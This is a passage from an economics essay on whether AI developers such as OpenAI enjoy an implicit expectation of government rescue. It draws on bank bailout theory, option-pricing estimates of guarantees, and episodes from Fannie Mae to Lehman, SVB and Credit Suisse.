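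A firm can benefit from seeming too big to fail even if no rescue ever comes. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Anton Leicht argues that this impression makes investors who fear a bubble feel safer putting money into OpenAI, and makes politicians more reluctant to withdraw favourable policies on permits, energy or copyright. He attributes the impression to the stock market's dependence on the AI boom, OpenAI's deals with powerful companies and foreign governments, and the strategic value of AI. Leicht doubts that a bailout is the main aim, because he doubts that OpenAI could regain investors' trust after one.

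A letter of 18 November 2025 on the Senate Banking Committee's website raised the possibility that OpenAI was pursuing "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government". OpenAI's deals don't settle whether it has such a strategy, because a company that expected enormous demand and no government help would also sign long contracts for chips, buildings and power. Whatever the motive, the deals would increase the losses if OpenAI failed.

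### Failing together

Small firms can gain protection by taking the same risks and failing together. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, model two banks that each choose one of two industries to lend to. If one bank fails, the other buys it. Little value is lost because the buyer knows how to run a bank, so the regulator doesn't need to step in. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would run the banks less well. The regulator then bails out the banks if doing so costs less than the value a sale to outsiders would destroy.

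Suppose each of two banks has a 20% chance of failing. If they lend to unrelated industries, both fail 4% of the time. If they lend to the same industry, and succeed or fail together, both fail 20% of the time. A bank that copies its rival gives up a 16% chance of surviving and buying the failed rival cheaply, but its chance of failing jointly and being rescued rises by 16 percentage points. It therefore copies if the rescue is worth more to its owners than the cheap purchase. Copying makes joint failure, the one situation in which the regulator can't refuse a rescue, five times as likely.

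The state could discourage banks from copying other banks by taking most of the shares in any bank it rescued. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that this works up to a point. In their model, owners left with too small a stake choose bad projects that benefit themselves, and the bank can become worth less than it would fetch in liquidation. That limit matters less where new owners and managers could run the firm as well as the old ones.

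A big bank can afford to buy a small one that fails, so it prefers to invest differently from small banks and survive when they fail. A small bank usually can't buy a big one, and it is more likely to be rescued if the big one fails too, so it copies the big bank's investments. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research on American lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84, in which regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large ones. They add that managers may also copy one another to protect their reputations, since a mistake is easier to excuse when everyone made it.

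In AI, the likely buyers of failing firms are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have large incomes from other businesses. The Open Markets Institute expects smaller firms that rent out AI computing, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, to be among the first in trouble in a downturn. It expects the cloud giants to try to buy them and to ask antitrust authorities to overlook the loss of competition. This would be the private solution in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, although the antitrust leniency would be a covert form of public help. It would work for one or two failures, but there might be too few buyers if a dozen firms with similar chips, loans and customers failed together. Their similarity would not prove that they were counting on a rescue, because each might have bought those chips simply as the best investment.

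### Borrowing that forces help for everyone

Officials may also help firms they never meant to help, because some of their tools can't be limited to particular firms. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) studies banks that fund long projects with short loans and need new money if a crisis comes before the projects pay. The central bank can make borrowing cheaper only for the whole economy, which transfers money from savers to borrowers and lets bad projects go ahead. Part of this harm is the same however many banks are in trouble, so making borrowing cheaper is worthwhile only when many are.

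Farhi and Tirole write that "it is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles". For example, suppose a general cut in borrowing costs does 10 units of damage and each bank failure does 3. The central bank will let three banks fail, because that does only 9 units of damage, but it will save four, whose failure would do 12. A bank that takes a risk alone is therefore likely to fail. But if nine others have taken the same risk, the central bank will cut borrowing costs anyway, and the tenth loses profit by holding back.

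In their model, a bank that expects a rescue can borrow more. Take a bank with 1 of its own money and a 25% chance of a crisis, in which each unit of investment needs a second unit of funding. Lenders can count on getting back 0.8 of that second unit, so at the normal interest rate (zero, for simplicity) they advance 0.8, and the bank must keep 0.2 in reserve for every unit it invests. If each unit also brings in 0.2 of safe income, the bank can invest 4 in total. Now suppose the bank expects the authorities to subsidise borrowing so heavily in a crisis that lenders will advance the full second unit. It then needs no reserve and can invest 5, a quarter more, even though nobody has yet adopted the policy.

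In Farhi and Tirole's model, breaking up large banks would achieve nothing, because ten small banks with the same short-term debt force the same response as one large bank. They recommend limits on short-term debt or a minimum reserve of cash. They also find that banks which can choose their risks prefer to be exposed to the same shock as other banks, whereas an ordinary investor would rather own something that does well when everything else does badly.

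Data-centre companies are in a similar position to these banks if they must renew their loans before their buildings earn enough to repay them. If a crash in AI shares led the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, the cut would help AI borrowers as well as home buyers and shops, and no official would have to decide that an AI company deserved saving. A White House promise does not cover rate cuts, because the Federal Reserve sets interest rates independently. The Open Markets Institute also foresees politicians using a recession with some other cause as an excuse to present support for AI companies as economic stimulus.

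### The statements of November 2025

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" at a *Wall Street Journal* conference in California on 5 November 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*, she said OpenAI was looking for "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" support. She said a guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing" and let a borrower raise more debt on the same equity. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." She also said there was "nothing to announce". Late that day, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, she wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments".

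Friar had described an explicit state guarantee, given before the lending. This is different from a bailout after a failure, though many people heard it as a request for one. The two advantages she named, cheaper debt and more of it, are also the two effects of guarantees that worry economists. Still, the state could charge for such a guarantee and set conditions.

Her chief executive, Sam Altman, made a broader remark in a podcast that appeared the same day. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* quotes him as expecting, given the size of AI's economic impact, that government "ends up as the insurer of last resort". On 6 November he wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government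 Bailout for AI* (2025). He made one exception, saying that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. His two views are compatible, because a person can think that governments should not rescue companies and still predict that they will.

David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote on the same Thursday, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He added that the country had at least five major developers of leading models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. A day later, unnamed officials said that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

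On Monday 24 November, Sacks wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, that a reversal "would risk recession", and that "We can’t afford to go backwards." (Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025) mistakenly gives the figure as nearly half of GDP itself.) The Open Markets Institute treats the post as an early sign of a campaign for a bailout. Sacks replied to such readings the next day, saying that they puzzled him, that he had already opposed a bailout, and that he did not think one was needed.

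In his first post, Sacks refused to pay for a rescue and explained why the country could lose one company. In his second, he estimated the damage that a collapse would do and explained why the country could not easily lose the boom. The posts are consistent, but a lender needs the damage estimate to judge whether the refusal will last. That estimate corresponds to the 60 that the state compares with the 40 in the game. Sacks later went further: in May 2026, after he had left his position, Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP* quoted him as writing that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy".

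### How an AI developer differs from a bank

A bank promises to return deposits on demand but has lent most of the money out. If depositors fear that it will fail, each has a reason to withdraw before the others, and the rush can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. An AI developer's customers have little to withdraw. If the developer's share price collapses, shareholders lose wealth but take no cash out of the company.

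The technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, sees no parallel between banks and technology companies. He thinks of a technology company as a group of talented people, and considers it useful that they move to other employers when the company fails. This nearly happened to OpenAI when its board dismissed Altman and almost all of its staff said they would move to Microsoft.

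The Open Markets Institute argues that technology companies can go through Chapter 11 like other companies because they do not hold the money that people use to pay bills. A large bank's bankruptcy is dangerous because it can freeze money that households and other banks need within days. The institute compares contagion to falling dominoes, which can be stopped either by holding up the first one or by keeping it from hitting the next. Jobs are also a weaker reason for a rescue than they were with carmakers. Nvidia and Alphabet together employ about 230,000 people, fewer than General Motors alone did in 2008, and OpenAI employs roughly 4,000.

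An AI company's assets could also survive its failure. Leicht notes that much of the planned spending is committed to data centres not yet built and chips not yet delivered, which nobody has to write off. Other firms could use the existing computing power, though they would pay less for it. A buyer could take over the models, which are computer files and do not wear out, although competitors' models may overtake them.

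One weakness in the case for orderly bankruptcy is that it may take too long. The Open Markets Institute itself stresses that AI chips last less than a decade and lose value quickly as new ones appear, so a slow bankruptcy could waste much of what it was meant to preserve. General Motors and Chrysler got through Chapter 11 in weeks, but they needed government loans to keep running. An orderly bankruptcy may therefore need public money, even if the old shareholders get none of it.

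The second is that lenders can run as well as depositors. A company that depends on renewing its loans can fail when lenders refuse. This is the danger in Farhi and Tirole's model, which has no panicking depositors. The funds behind some of those loans are vulnerable too. The institute reports that a growing number of private investment firms have had to limit withdrawals to keep their funds from collapsing.

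### Saving the firm, the sector or the financial system

Those who expect a rescue anyway usually begin with national security. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist quoted by Albergotti, argues that if winning an AI race against China is "existential", bailouts are the natural endpoint. Congress guaranteed Lockheed's loans in 1971 largely because the company was a vital defence contractor. But a country can need advanced AI without needing a particular developer. If several developers can do the work, national security is a reason to preserve the sector's researchers, models and computing power, which a new owner could do.

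The Open Markets Institute rejects even this, because it considers generative AI too unreliable for military use. It relies partly on tests from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved so much since then that this is the weakest part of its case. Leicht raises a more serious objection to letting one firm fail. OpenAI has become almost synonymous with the industry, and he finds it hard to see how it could fail without bringing down the deals and confidence that support its rivals. If he is right, an argument for saving the sector is also an argument for saving OpenAI. But he also thinks a crash would weaken the security argument when companies most needed it, because voters would ask why such a vital technology had missed its revenue targets.

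A second argument rests on how much AI investment contributes to economic growth. Fortune (2025) reports Deutsche Bank's view that the United States would be close to recession without AI-related spending. In the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), spending on information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of 2% GDP growth. AI's net contribution was smaller, because that category includes much software and research unrelated to AI and GDP subtracts imported equipment. The Open Markets Institute cites data suggesting that AI added little or nothing to GDP in 2025.

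Even if the larger figures are right, rescuing a company would probably do little to sustain growth. Investment adds to growth only when it rises, so the contribution would disappear if companies kept building at the same pace. Repaying a failed developer's lenders would not cause anyone to start a new data centre. To preserve this source of growth, a government would have to pay for construction that investors no longer wanted to fund. Otherwise it could let the boom end and support demand elsewhere, as the Open Markets Institute recommends.

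Similarly, a stock market crash would give no reason to protect any one company's shareholders or lenders, since households would spend less because of the fall in the whole market. In March 2026, eight American technology companies made up 36% of the value of the S&P 500 share index, compared with 15% for the top eight at the peak of the dot-com bubble. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that people spend about two cents less for each dollar they lose in shares. A fall of $10 trillion, the lower end of Hepp's stress range, would therefore reduce spending by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Housing losses have at least twice the effect per dollar, and housing made up half of the wealth people lost in 2008. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens adds 0.35% for lost AI investment and gets a total of about 1%, which he calls "halfway to recession".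 A drop of that size might well persuade a central bank to cut interest rates.

Lenders' exposure is the strongest reason for some kind of public action, but it is also the weakest reason for saving an AI company. If losses on AI debt threatened banks or insurers, the state could support those institutions directly and let the borrower go bankrupt. The Open Markets Institute would rather transfer a failed financial firm to its creditors at once, which economists call "speed bankruptcy". Either way, the AI company's owners could lose everything, but its lenders might still expect to avoid losses. In the data-centre example, that expectation was enough to make the owners gamble.

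Officials could also keep a cloud computing service running without saving the firm that provides it, and they would have good reason to. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airports, courts and public healthcare.

### When officials have a weekend to decide

These distinctions are harder to draw in a crisis. The Open Markets Institute says that the four American banks with close ties to the technology industry that failed in 2023 held only 2.5% of the market and posed no real risk of contagion. Regulators still protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors after a weekend of pressure from its wealthy clients. If the institute is right about that episode, its other arguments are less reassuring, because lenders will expect even an unjustified rescue if they think frightened officials, with poor information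 and under pressure from powerful people, would consider it safer to pay.

Voters' anger at bailouts, however, can make a refusal more believable. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (2026), the campaigners Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis argue that Barack Obama's administration was hobbled by the belief that it had rescued bankers and abandoned ordinary people, and they urge Democrats to refuse to bail out the AI industry. On 20 November 2026, as Nvidia's shares fell, watchdog groups urged lawmakers to rule out bailouts in advance, according to Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'* (2026). Such campaigns can make it more politically damaging to go back on a refusal, but Congress passed the 2008 bailouts even though they were unpopular too.

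A narrower refusal may be easier to believe than a total one. *Let the Worst One Fail*, a paper on banks, shows that a government which cannot refuse help to a whole industry can still discourage recklessness by supporting the best performers and closing or merging the worst. Each bank then has a reason to avoid being last. Sacks's remark about five developers implies something similar, since a state that could count on four survivors could let the fifth fail. The threat would be much harder to carry out if all five had the same lenders and had made the same bet.

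## The value of an uncertain rescue

Lenders charge less when they think a rescue is possible, even if they are far from sure. Economists can calculate what a guarantee would be worth if it were sure to be honoured. They have also tried to infer from bond and share prices what rescue investors expect, but the same prices usually fit more than one explanation.

### A guarantee as an option

A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price on a fixed date. Its owner uses it only if the asset is then worth less than that price. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed that anyone who guarantees a company's debt has in effect given the lenders a put option on the company's assets. When the debt falls due, the guarantor pays nothing if the assets cover it and otherwise pays the shortfall, as the seller of a put option would.

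Merton could therefore value a guarantee with the option formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973. The method is now standard in banking research. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies it to stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value. The value of the guarantee is

*G* = *D*e^(−*rT*) *N*(−*d*₂) − *V N*(−*d*₁)

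where

*d*₁ = [ln(*V*/*D*) + (*r* + *σ*²/2)*T*] / (*σ*√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − *σ*√*T*

Here *V* is the value of the assets today, *D* is the debt, *T* is the number of years until the debt is due, and *r* is the riskless interest rate. Volatility, *σ*, measures how much the value of the assets fluctuates in a year. *N*(*x*) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below *x*.

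For a company with assets of 100 and a debt of 80 due in a year, at an interest rate of zero and a volatility of 20%, the guarantee is worth 80 × 0.155 − 100 × 0.112, or about 1.2. Raising the volatility to 40% increases its value to 80 × 0.360 − 100 × 0.224, or about 6.4.

| Volatility | Value of guarantee | Lenders advance without a guarantee | Lenders advance with one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.2 | 78.8 | 80 |
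| 30% | 3.5 | 76.5 | 80 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 73.6 | 80 |

Without a guarantee, lenders who can see the risk lend less in return for the same promise to repay 80, so the owners bear the cost of the volatility they choose. With a free guarantee, lenders advance 80 whatever the company does. Doubling the volatility then makes the owners 5.2 richer and the guarantor 5.2 poorer, although the assets are still worth 100. Borrowing more has a similar effect. At a volatility of 20%, raising the debt from 80 to 90 triples the value of the guarantee to about 3.6.

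An uncertain rescue is worth a fraction of these sums. If lenders see a 10% chance of a rescue, whatever the size of the shortfall, its value is about 0.12 at the lower volatility and 0.64 at the higher one. Taking more risk is therefore still rewarded, but less than it would be if the rescue were certain.

The formula assumes that values move smoothly and that everyone knows the volatility. Real markets crash more often than a bell curve implies, so the formula probably undervalues a guarantee for a company whose worth depends on a few large bets, which may be true of an AI developer.

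### The borrowing advantage of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The best-known implicit guarantee covered Fannie Mae and a similar company, Freddie Mac. Congress had chartered both to buy mortgages, and they financed the purchases largely by selling bonds. Every prospectus stated that the government did not back the debt, and in the autumn of 2003 the Treasury secretary, John Snow, twice told Congress that no implicit guarantee existed. Most buyers of the bonds believed in one anyway, because the companies were huge and had a credit line from the Treasury and exemptions that ordinary companies lacked.

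In *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity*, Passmore (2005) estimated what this belief was worth from a comparison of yields on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bonds with those on bonds of similar maturity from highly rated financial firms. The two companies paid about 42 basis points (0.42 percentage points) less on long-term debt and about 13 less on short-term debt, or roughly 40 less overall. That saved them about $5.6 billion a year on their combined debt of $1.4 trillion.

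Passmore then simulated many paths for interest rates and the companies' growth, and estimated the present value of the advantage at $122 billion to $182 billion before subtracting any benefit to home buyers. Shareholders kept $53 billion to $106 billion of this, or 44% to 89% of the companies' market value. Only about 16% of the saving on debt reached home buyers, whose mortgage rates fell by about 7 basis points. He also concluded that the two companies would have held more than twice as much capital per dollar of assets if they had been purely private.

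A gap in yields can reflect more than a belief in rescue. The companies' bonds were exempt from securities registration and from some of the rules that limited what banks could hold, and investors might have paid extra for those exemptions alone. But the gap would understate the value of the belief if lenders also expected the state to save the large banks among the comparison firms.

In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and supported them so that they could pay their lenders. Investors who had ignored official denials that the government backed the companies' debt were proved right. This makes a statement such as Sacks's "no federal bailout" less reassuring, but no AI developer has a congressional charter or a Treasury credit line that lenders could take as a sign of government backing.

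### Crash insurance on bank shares

Share options can help show whether investors expect a rescue that would protect shareholders. *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) compares two ways to insure a portfolio of American bank shares against a crash. An investor can buy a put option on each bank separately, or a single put on a fund that holds them all.

Suppose two banks' shares each trade at 100. Investors can insure against a fall with a separate option on each bank, which covers any fall below 80, or with a single option on the pair, which covers any fall in their combined price below 160. If one bank falls to 40 and the other does not move, the separate options pay 40 and the single option pays 20. If both fall to 40, either form of insurance pays 80. The separate options therefore cost more. Suppose investors also think the state would prevent both banks from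 collapsing together but might let one fail. This expectation removes most of the single option's value but a smaller part of the separate options' value, so the gap between the two prices widens.

Kelly and colleagues used daily prices of one-year options from January 2003 to June 2009. Before the crisis, the gap for financial companies never exceeded 3.3 cents per dollar insured. In March 2009 it reached 12.4 cents, and the separate options cost 69% more than the single one. Bank shares were also moving together more closely, which should have narrowed the gap.

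To estimate the size of the expected rescue, Kelly and colleagues fitted an option-pricing model with a floor below which the state would not let bank shares fall as a group. The best fit put the floor 36% below the current price. By pricing the same risks again without the floor, they estimated that the expected rescue had cut the cost of crash insurance by 73%. It was worth an average of $282 billion to shareholders during the crisis, or 16.4% of the value of their shares. They call these figures coarse and warn that the results depend on the model.

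Several rival explanations fit the evidence badly. If investors had simply become more fearful, insurance against a general crash should have become more expensive relative to insurance on single banks. A ban on short selling is also unlikely to explain the prices, because it lasted only a few weeks and exempted the dealers who sold options. If traders had doubted that the option sellers could pay, announcements that made a rescue more likely should have narrowed the gap between the two insurance prices, but on average they widened it.

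The model treats the floor as certain, whereas investors may have expected a more generous but less likely rescue, which could produce similar prices. They may also have expected emergency lending to make the banks' assets safer, which would limit a joint crash without paying shareholders directly. These explanations therefore remain hard to separate.

The study also covers a technology crash, in which a fund of technology and telecoms shares fell 82% after March 2000, almost as far as the financial fund fell later. The gap averaged 5.6 cents, below the 6.1 cents that a standard model without any rescue predicted. Investors in technology shares therefore showed no sign of expecting the state to limit their losses. This is the closest precedent for a fall in AI shares, but it covers only shareholders. Lenders to the same companies may have had different expectations.

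### Bank debt before and after Lehman

Lenders' expectations show up more directly in the cost of debt. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) studied the largest American banks in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), they fitted a model of bank values to six banks' accounts and the prices of their debt, shares and share options. Before the 2008 crisis, prices implied about a 5% chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors lose money if it became insolvent. After the crisis, the implied chance rose to around 10% and at times to 20%. For the same risk of insolvency, the banks then paid roughly 170% more than before to borrow from wholesale lenders, the professional investors who supply much of a large bank's funding.

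An earlier version of the research produced much lower estimates. In *Still Too Big to Fail?* (Duffie, 2020), the chance of a rescue falls from 65% before Lehman's failure to about 20% in the decade after it. The published estimates start at 95% and never fall much below 80%. The difference matters a good deal for judging whether large banks still have an implicit guarantee.

The two sets of figures have more in common than they seem to. The extra interest that lenders demand for the risk of default is roughly

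extra interest = chance of insolvency × chance of no rescue × share of the loan lost

Suppose the chance of insolvency is 2%. A 5% chance of no rescue with a 60% loss gives an expected loss of 0.06%, as does a 10% chance with a 30% loss. A researcher who sees only the interest rate cannot distinguish these cases and needs a model to estimate the chance of no rescue. The proportional change in that chance is easier to estimate. It rises from 35% to 80%, a factor of 2.3, in the draft and by a factor of two to four in the published paper. Both increases are broadly in line with debt that costs 2.7 times as much.

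These are also risk-neutral probabilities, which give extra weight to outcomes that investors particularly dislike. They are useful for pricing a loan but are not simple forecasts of what officials will do.

Falasconi addresses the further difficulty that a bank may borrow less once it loses its protection. Worse assets should raise both a bank's interest rate and its chance of default, whereas weaker belief in a rescue should raise its interest rate but lower its chance of default. He uses this difference to explain why large American banks paid 34 basis points more to borrow after 2010 than before 2008. Weaker belief in a rescue added 28 basis points and worse assets added 18, while tighter capital rules subtracted about 12. His estimated chance of rescue falls from 94% before the crisis to 75% around the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, then recovers to about 85%.

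That law set up a procedure for making creditors bear a failed bank's losses. Lenders might therefore have raised their rates because they expected to lose more if a bank failed without a rescue, even if they thought a rescue was as likely as before. The result depends on how well the model separates this effect from a change in the expected chance of a rescue. The same problem would arise with AI, where a low interest rate on a data-centre loan might reflect a strong tenant's lease as easily as a hope of public money.

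### Known odds, disagreement and ambiguity

The estimates above reduce the market's view to one probability. But lenders may disagree about the odds of a rescue or be unable to estimate them, and these two cases have different consequences for borrowers.

In the data-centre example, where the owners put in 20 and borrow 80, the owners prefer the risky plan once lenders put the chance of rescue above about 13%. Suppose five lenders put it at 0%, 5%, 5%, 15% and 25%. If they all put it at 10%, which is their average, the owners would choose the safe plan. But the owners can borrow from the lender who puts it at 25%, who asks for only 101.4 in repayment. The risky plan is then worth 35.1 to the owners, against 32 for the safe one, so they choose the risky plan.

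The lender most confident of a rescue is also the most likely to have overestimated the chance of one. If the true chance is 10%, that lender gets back 75.7 on average for the 80 it lent, a loss of 4.3. The owners gain 3.1, and taxpayers lose 2.9.

Disagreement matters less if the hopeful lenders have little money. If each of the five lenders could supply only a fifth of the loan, the owners would need them all, would owe about 108.4 in total and would choose the safe plan. But if one lender expected 25% and the others all expected 10%, a little over a fifth of the loan from the hopeful lender would be enough to change that choice. A survey of average opinion could therefore miss the belief that changes the borrower's decision.

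Ambiguity means a lender cannot settle on a probability of rescue. Suppose it thinks only that the chance is between 0% and 50%. If it used the midpoint of 25%, it would ask for 101.4 and the owners would gamble. A cautious lender might instead plan for the worst case, in which no rescue is possible, and ask for 113.3, which would lead the owners to choose the safe plan.

The same caution can cause a sudden jump in borrowing costs. Suppose lenders think the chance of rescue is between 50% and 100%, and some event widens the range to 0–100%. Lenders who use the midpoint raise the sum they ask for from 85.6 to 92.5. Those who plan for the worst case raise it from 92.5 to 113.3, an increase three times as large. A company that has to renew its loans that week may be unable to do so.

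### The case for keeping banks guessing

Some central bankers deliberately do not disclose which banks they would help, so that lenders keep checking on every bank and managers do not count on being saved. Gerald Corrigan popularised the term "constructive ambiguity" for this policy around 1990, when he was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

The economist Xavier Freixas found support for this in a model where rescues are costly for the central bank. The central bank's best policy is to save only some of the banks that qualify, in effect at random. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* models a bank that holds more capital and cash than the rules require if the authority can commit to helping only some of the time, unless holding them is too expensive.

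Making officials stick to the random choice is difficult. In the two-step game, refusing a rescue cost the public 60 and granting one cost 40. An official who tossed a coin and got "refuse" would still save the public 20 by granting the rescue anyway. Vague language does not change those costs, so firms that can work them out will expect a rescue. Freixas allows for this, since he finds that the central bank should always save a bank whose failure would cost society too much.

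*Uncertainty as Commitment* (Nosal and Ordoñez, 2013) identifies a way around the problem that does not require officials to hide anything. When the first bank gets into trouble, officials may not know whether it is an isolated case, in which a healthy bank can take it over, or the start of a general crisis. Suppose a rescue costs 4, while refusing costs nothing if the trouble is isolated and 6 if it is general. Officials will refuse as long as they think the chance of a general crisis is below two-thirds. Waiting also lets them see whether more banks fail, and they can still rescue those that do.

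No bank then wants to be the first to fail, so each has a reason to borrow a little less and keep a little more cash than its rivals. Nosal and Ordoñez call this strategic restraint. In their basic model, banks take no more risk than they would if the government could commit to never rescuing anyone. If luck also affects which bank fails first, restraint is weaker but does not disappear.

Banks show more restraint when there are many of them, because a healthy one is then more likely to be able to buy the first to fail. Restraint is weaker when one bank is much larger than the rest. No rival could absorb that bank, so it expects help even if it fails first and borrows freely. Smaller banks then need to be only slightly safer than the large one to avoid failing first. If one AI developer became so large that nobody could take it over, its rivals might also settle for being only slightly safer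 than it.

Officials sometimes approve a rescue without waiting to learn more. Nosal and Ordoñez mention Continental Illinois, a large bank that American regulators rescued in 1984. William Isaac, then head of the federal deposit insurer, recalled that his staff had few figures and thought more than 2,000 banks might be in danger. If refusing a rescue in a general crisis caused losses of 60 instead of 6, officials would pay 4 for a rescue even if they put the chance of such a crisis at only 7%.

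### Lobbying and runs

Vagueness about rescues gives companies a reason to lobby. Suppose the data-centre company has failed with assets of 30 and debts of 92.5, and its lenders stand to lose 62.5. Lobbying that raised the chance of a rescue from 50% to 60% would be worth up to 6.25 to them. Under a firm rule, there would be less to gain from lobbying after the failure, though companies would have had reason to lobby when the rule was written.

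Uncertainty about a rescue can also start a run. A lender who thought a rescue fairly likely and then begins to doubt it has a strong reason to withdraw its money before others do. Lenders who are certain of repayment have no need to hurry, and those who never expected help will have charged for the risk or not lent at all. Nosal and Ordoñez cite research by Cukierman and Izhakian in which uncertainty about policy causes a sudden financial collapse because investors plan for the worst case. Uncertainty therefore restrains borrowing only if it worries lenders before they lend. If they start to worry afterwards, the borrower has already taken the risk and may lose its funding as well.

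### Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns by guaranteeing $30 billion of claims. This protected Bear's lenders, but the deal announced for its shareholders was only $2 a share. Kelly and colleagues therefore count the sale as bad news for anyone hoping shareholders would be rescued, and the gap in option prices narrowed at first.

Hett and Schmidt (2013), in *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, found that after the Bear Stearns rescue, the price of insuring debt against default became less closely linked to share prices for investment banks and other large financial firms. Both prices should react when a bank becomes riskier, but the price of insurance reacts less if lenders expect a rescue that protects them but not shareholders. With a 50% chance of such a rescue, for instance, it should react half as much. The weaker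 link suggests that lenders thought a rescue had become more likely.

On 15 September the government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, partly to make lenders careful again, though officials had hoped another company would take it over. The next day the government rescued AIG. Hett and Schmidt found that in the period that followed, the prices of bank debt almost stopped reflecting the risks of individual banks. The damage from Lehman's failure had apparently convinced investors that no government would allow another. The debt prices of non-financial companies did not change in this way, which makes a general market disturbance a less likely explanation. But the period also includes that autumn's large rescue packages, so the method cannot separate their effects from those of Lehman's failure and AIG's rescue, or separate those two from each other.

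This seems to contradict the finding that belief in rescues fell after the crisis. Timing partly explains the difference. Hett and Schmidt study the panic itself, when governments were rescuing one firm after another, whereas Berndt and colleagues compare the years before it with the decade after, when new laws were in force. But Falasconi's estimate of the chance of rescue already drops around Lehman's collapse, so timing is not the full explanation. How the refusal to rescue Lehman affected lenders' beliefs is still disputed.

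The order of events also fits the theory of strategic restraint poorly. A government that wanted to wait and learn would have let the first firm fail and saved later ones. American officials instead protected the first firm's lenders, refused to rescue the second firm and rescued the third a day later. Since the second firm was the one refused, a bank would not have protected itself in the summer of 2008 by trying to avoid being the first to fail.

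Government announcements also kept changing what shareholders expected to receive, long after the banks had made the loans that got them into trouble. In October 2008 the Treasury announced that it would buy up to $250 billion of preferred shares in banks, which diluted the existing owners, and the gap in option prices fell by 2.8 cents. In March 2009, when the government launched a programme to lend against bonds backed by consumer and business loans, the gap rose by 2.9 cents.

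### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

The technology companies that kept uninsured millions at Silicon Valley Bank may have been counting on a rescue, or they may never have thought about the bank's condition. The second explanation better fits the run on 9 March 2023, when they withdrew $42 billion in a day. Uncertainty about a rescue had not made customers careful while the bank was taking risks, but it helped cause the run, which led to the rescue of all the depositors.

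As part of the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, governments prepared a procedure called bail-in, in which a failing bank's creditors give up part of their claims and receive shares in return. Duffie wrote in 2020 that nobody yet knew whether governments would have the resolve to use it on a very large bank. The test came in March 2023, when Credit Suisse lost its customers' confidence. The Swiss authorities had a bail-in plan available, but they instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with public guarantees and emergency loans.

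The terms of Credit Suisse's rescue surprised many lenders. UBS paid the bank's shareholders about 3 billion Swiss francs, while the Swiss regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis. This reversed the usual order, in which shareholders bear losses before bondholders. Investors promptly sold similar bonds of other European banks, and regulators in the European Union and Britain had to state publicly that they would make shareholders bear losses first. A holder of the cancelled bonds could have correctly predicted that the state would step in and still have lost the whole investment.

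## What banks did when protection was given or withdrawn

Prices can show that investors expect a rescue, but not what a protected firm does with its cheaper funding. To learn that, economists have had to study firms' behaviour, and most of the good evidence comes from banks.

Governments tend to extend protection during crises, when banks' risks are also changing for other reasons. The best studies therefore compare two groups of similar banks, only one of which gained or lost protection. If risky lending rises from 10% to 15% of loans at banks that gained protection, and from 10% to 12% at the others over the same years, the estimated effect of protection is 3 percentage points. This estimate is reliable only if risky lending would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the new protection.

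### When depositors stop watching

Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states passed laws to insure bank deposits. State-chartered banks could join, and in some states had to, but federally chartered national banks could not. In *Stealing Deposits*, Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) compared insured banks in Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota with national banks in the same states and with uninsured banks nearby. They estimate that insurance increased a bank's deposits by about 31% and its loans by about 25%. Insured banks also reduced their cash by about 3.5% of assets and their capital, the owners' own funds, by about 2.6% of assets, which left them with less to draw on when loans went bad.

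Uninsured banks lost deposits if they had little capital, many loans or a lot of repossessed property. At insured banks, depositors largely ignored these warning signs. The timing also suggests that insurance was the cause. Nebraska and South Dakota passed deposit insurance laws in 1909 that never took effect, and deposits at their state banks jumped only after working schemes began in 1911 and 1916. Calomiris and Jaremski conclude that anticipating insurance was not enough to make depositors move their money.

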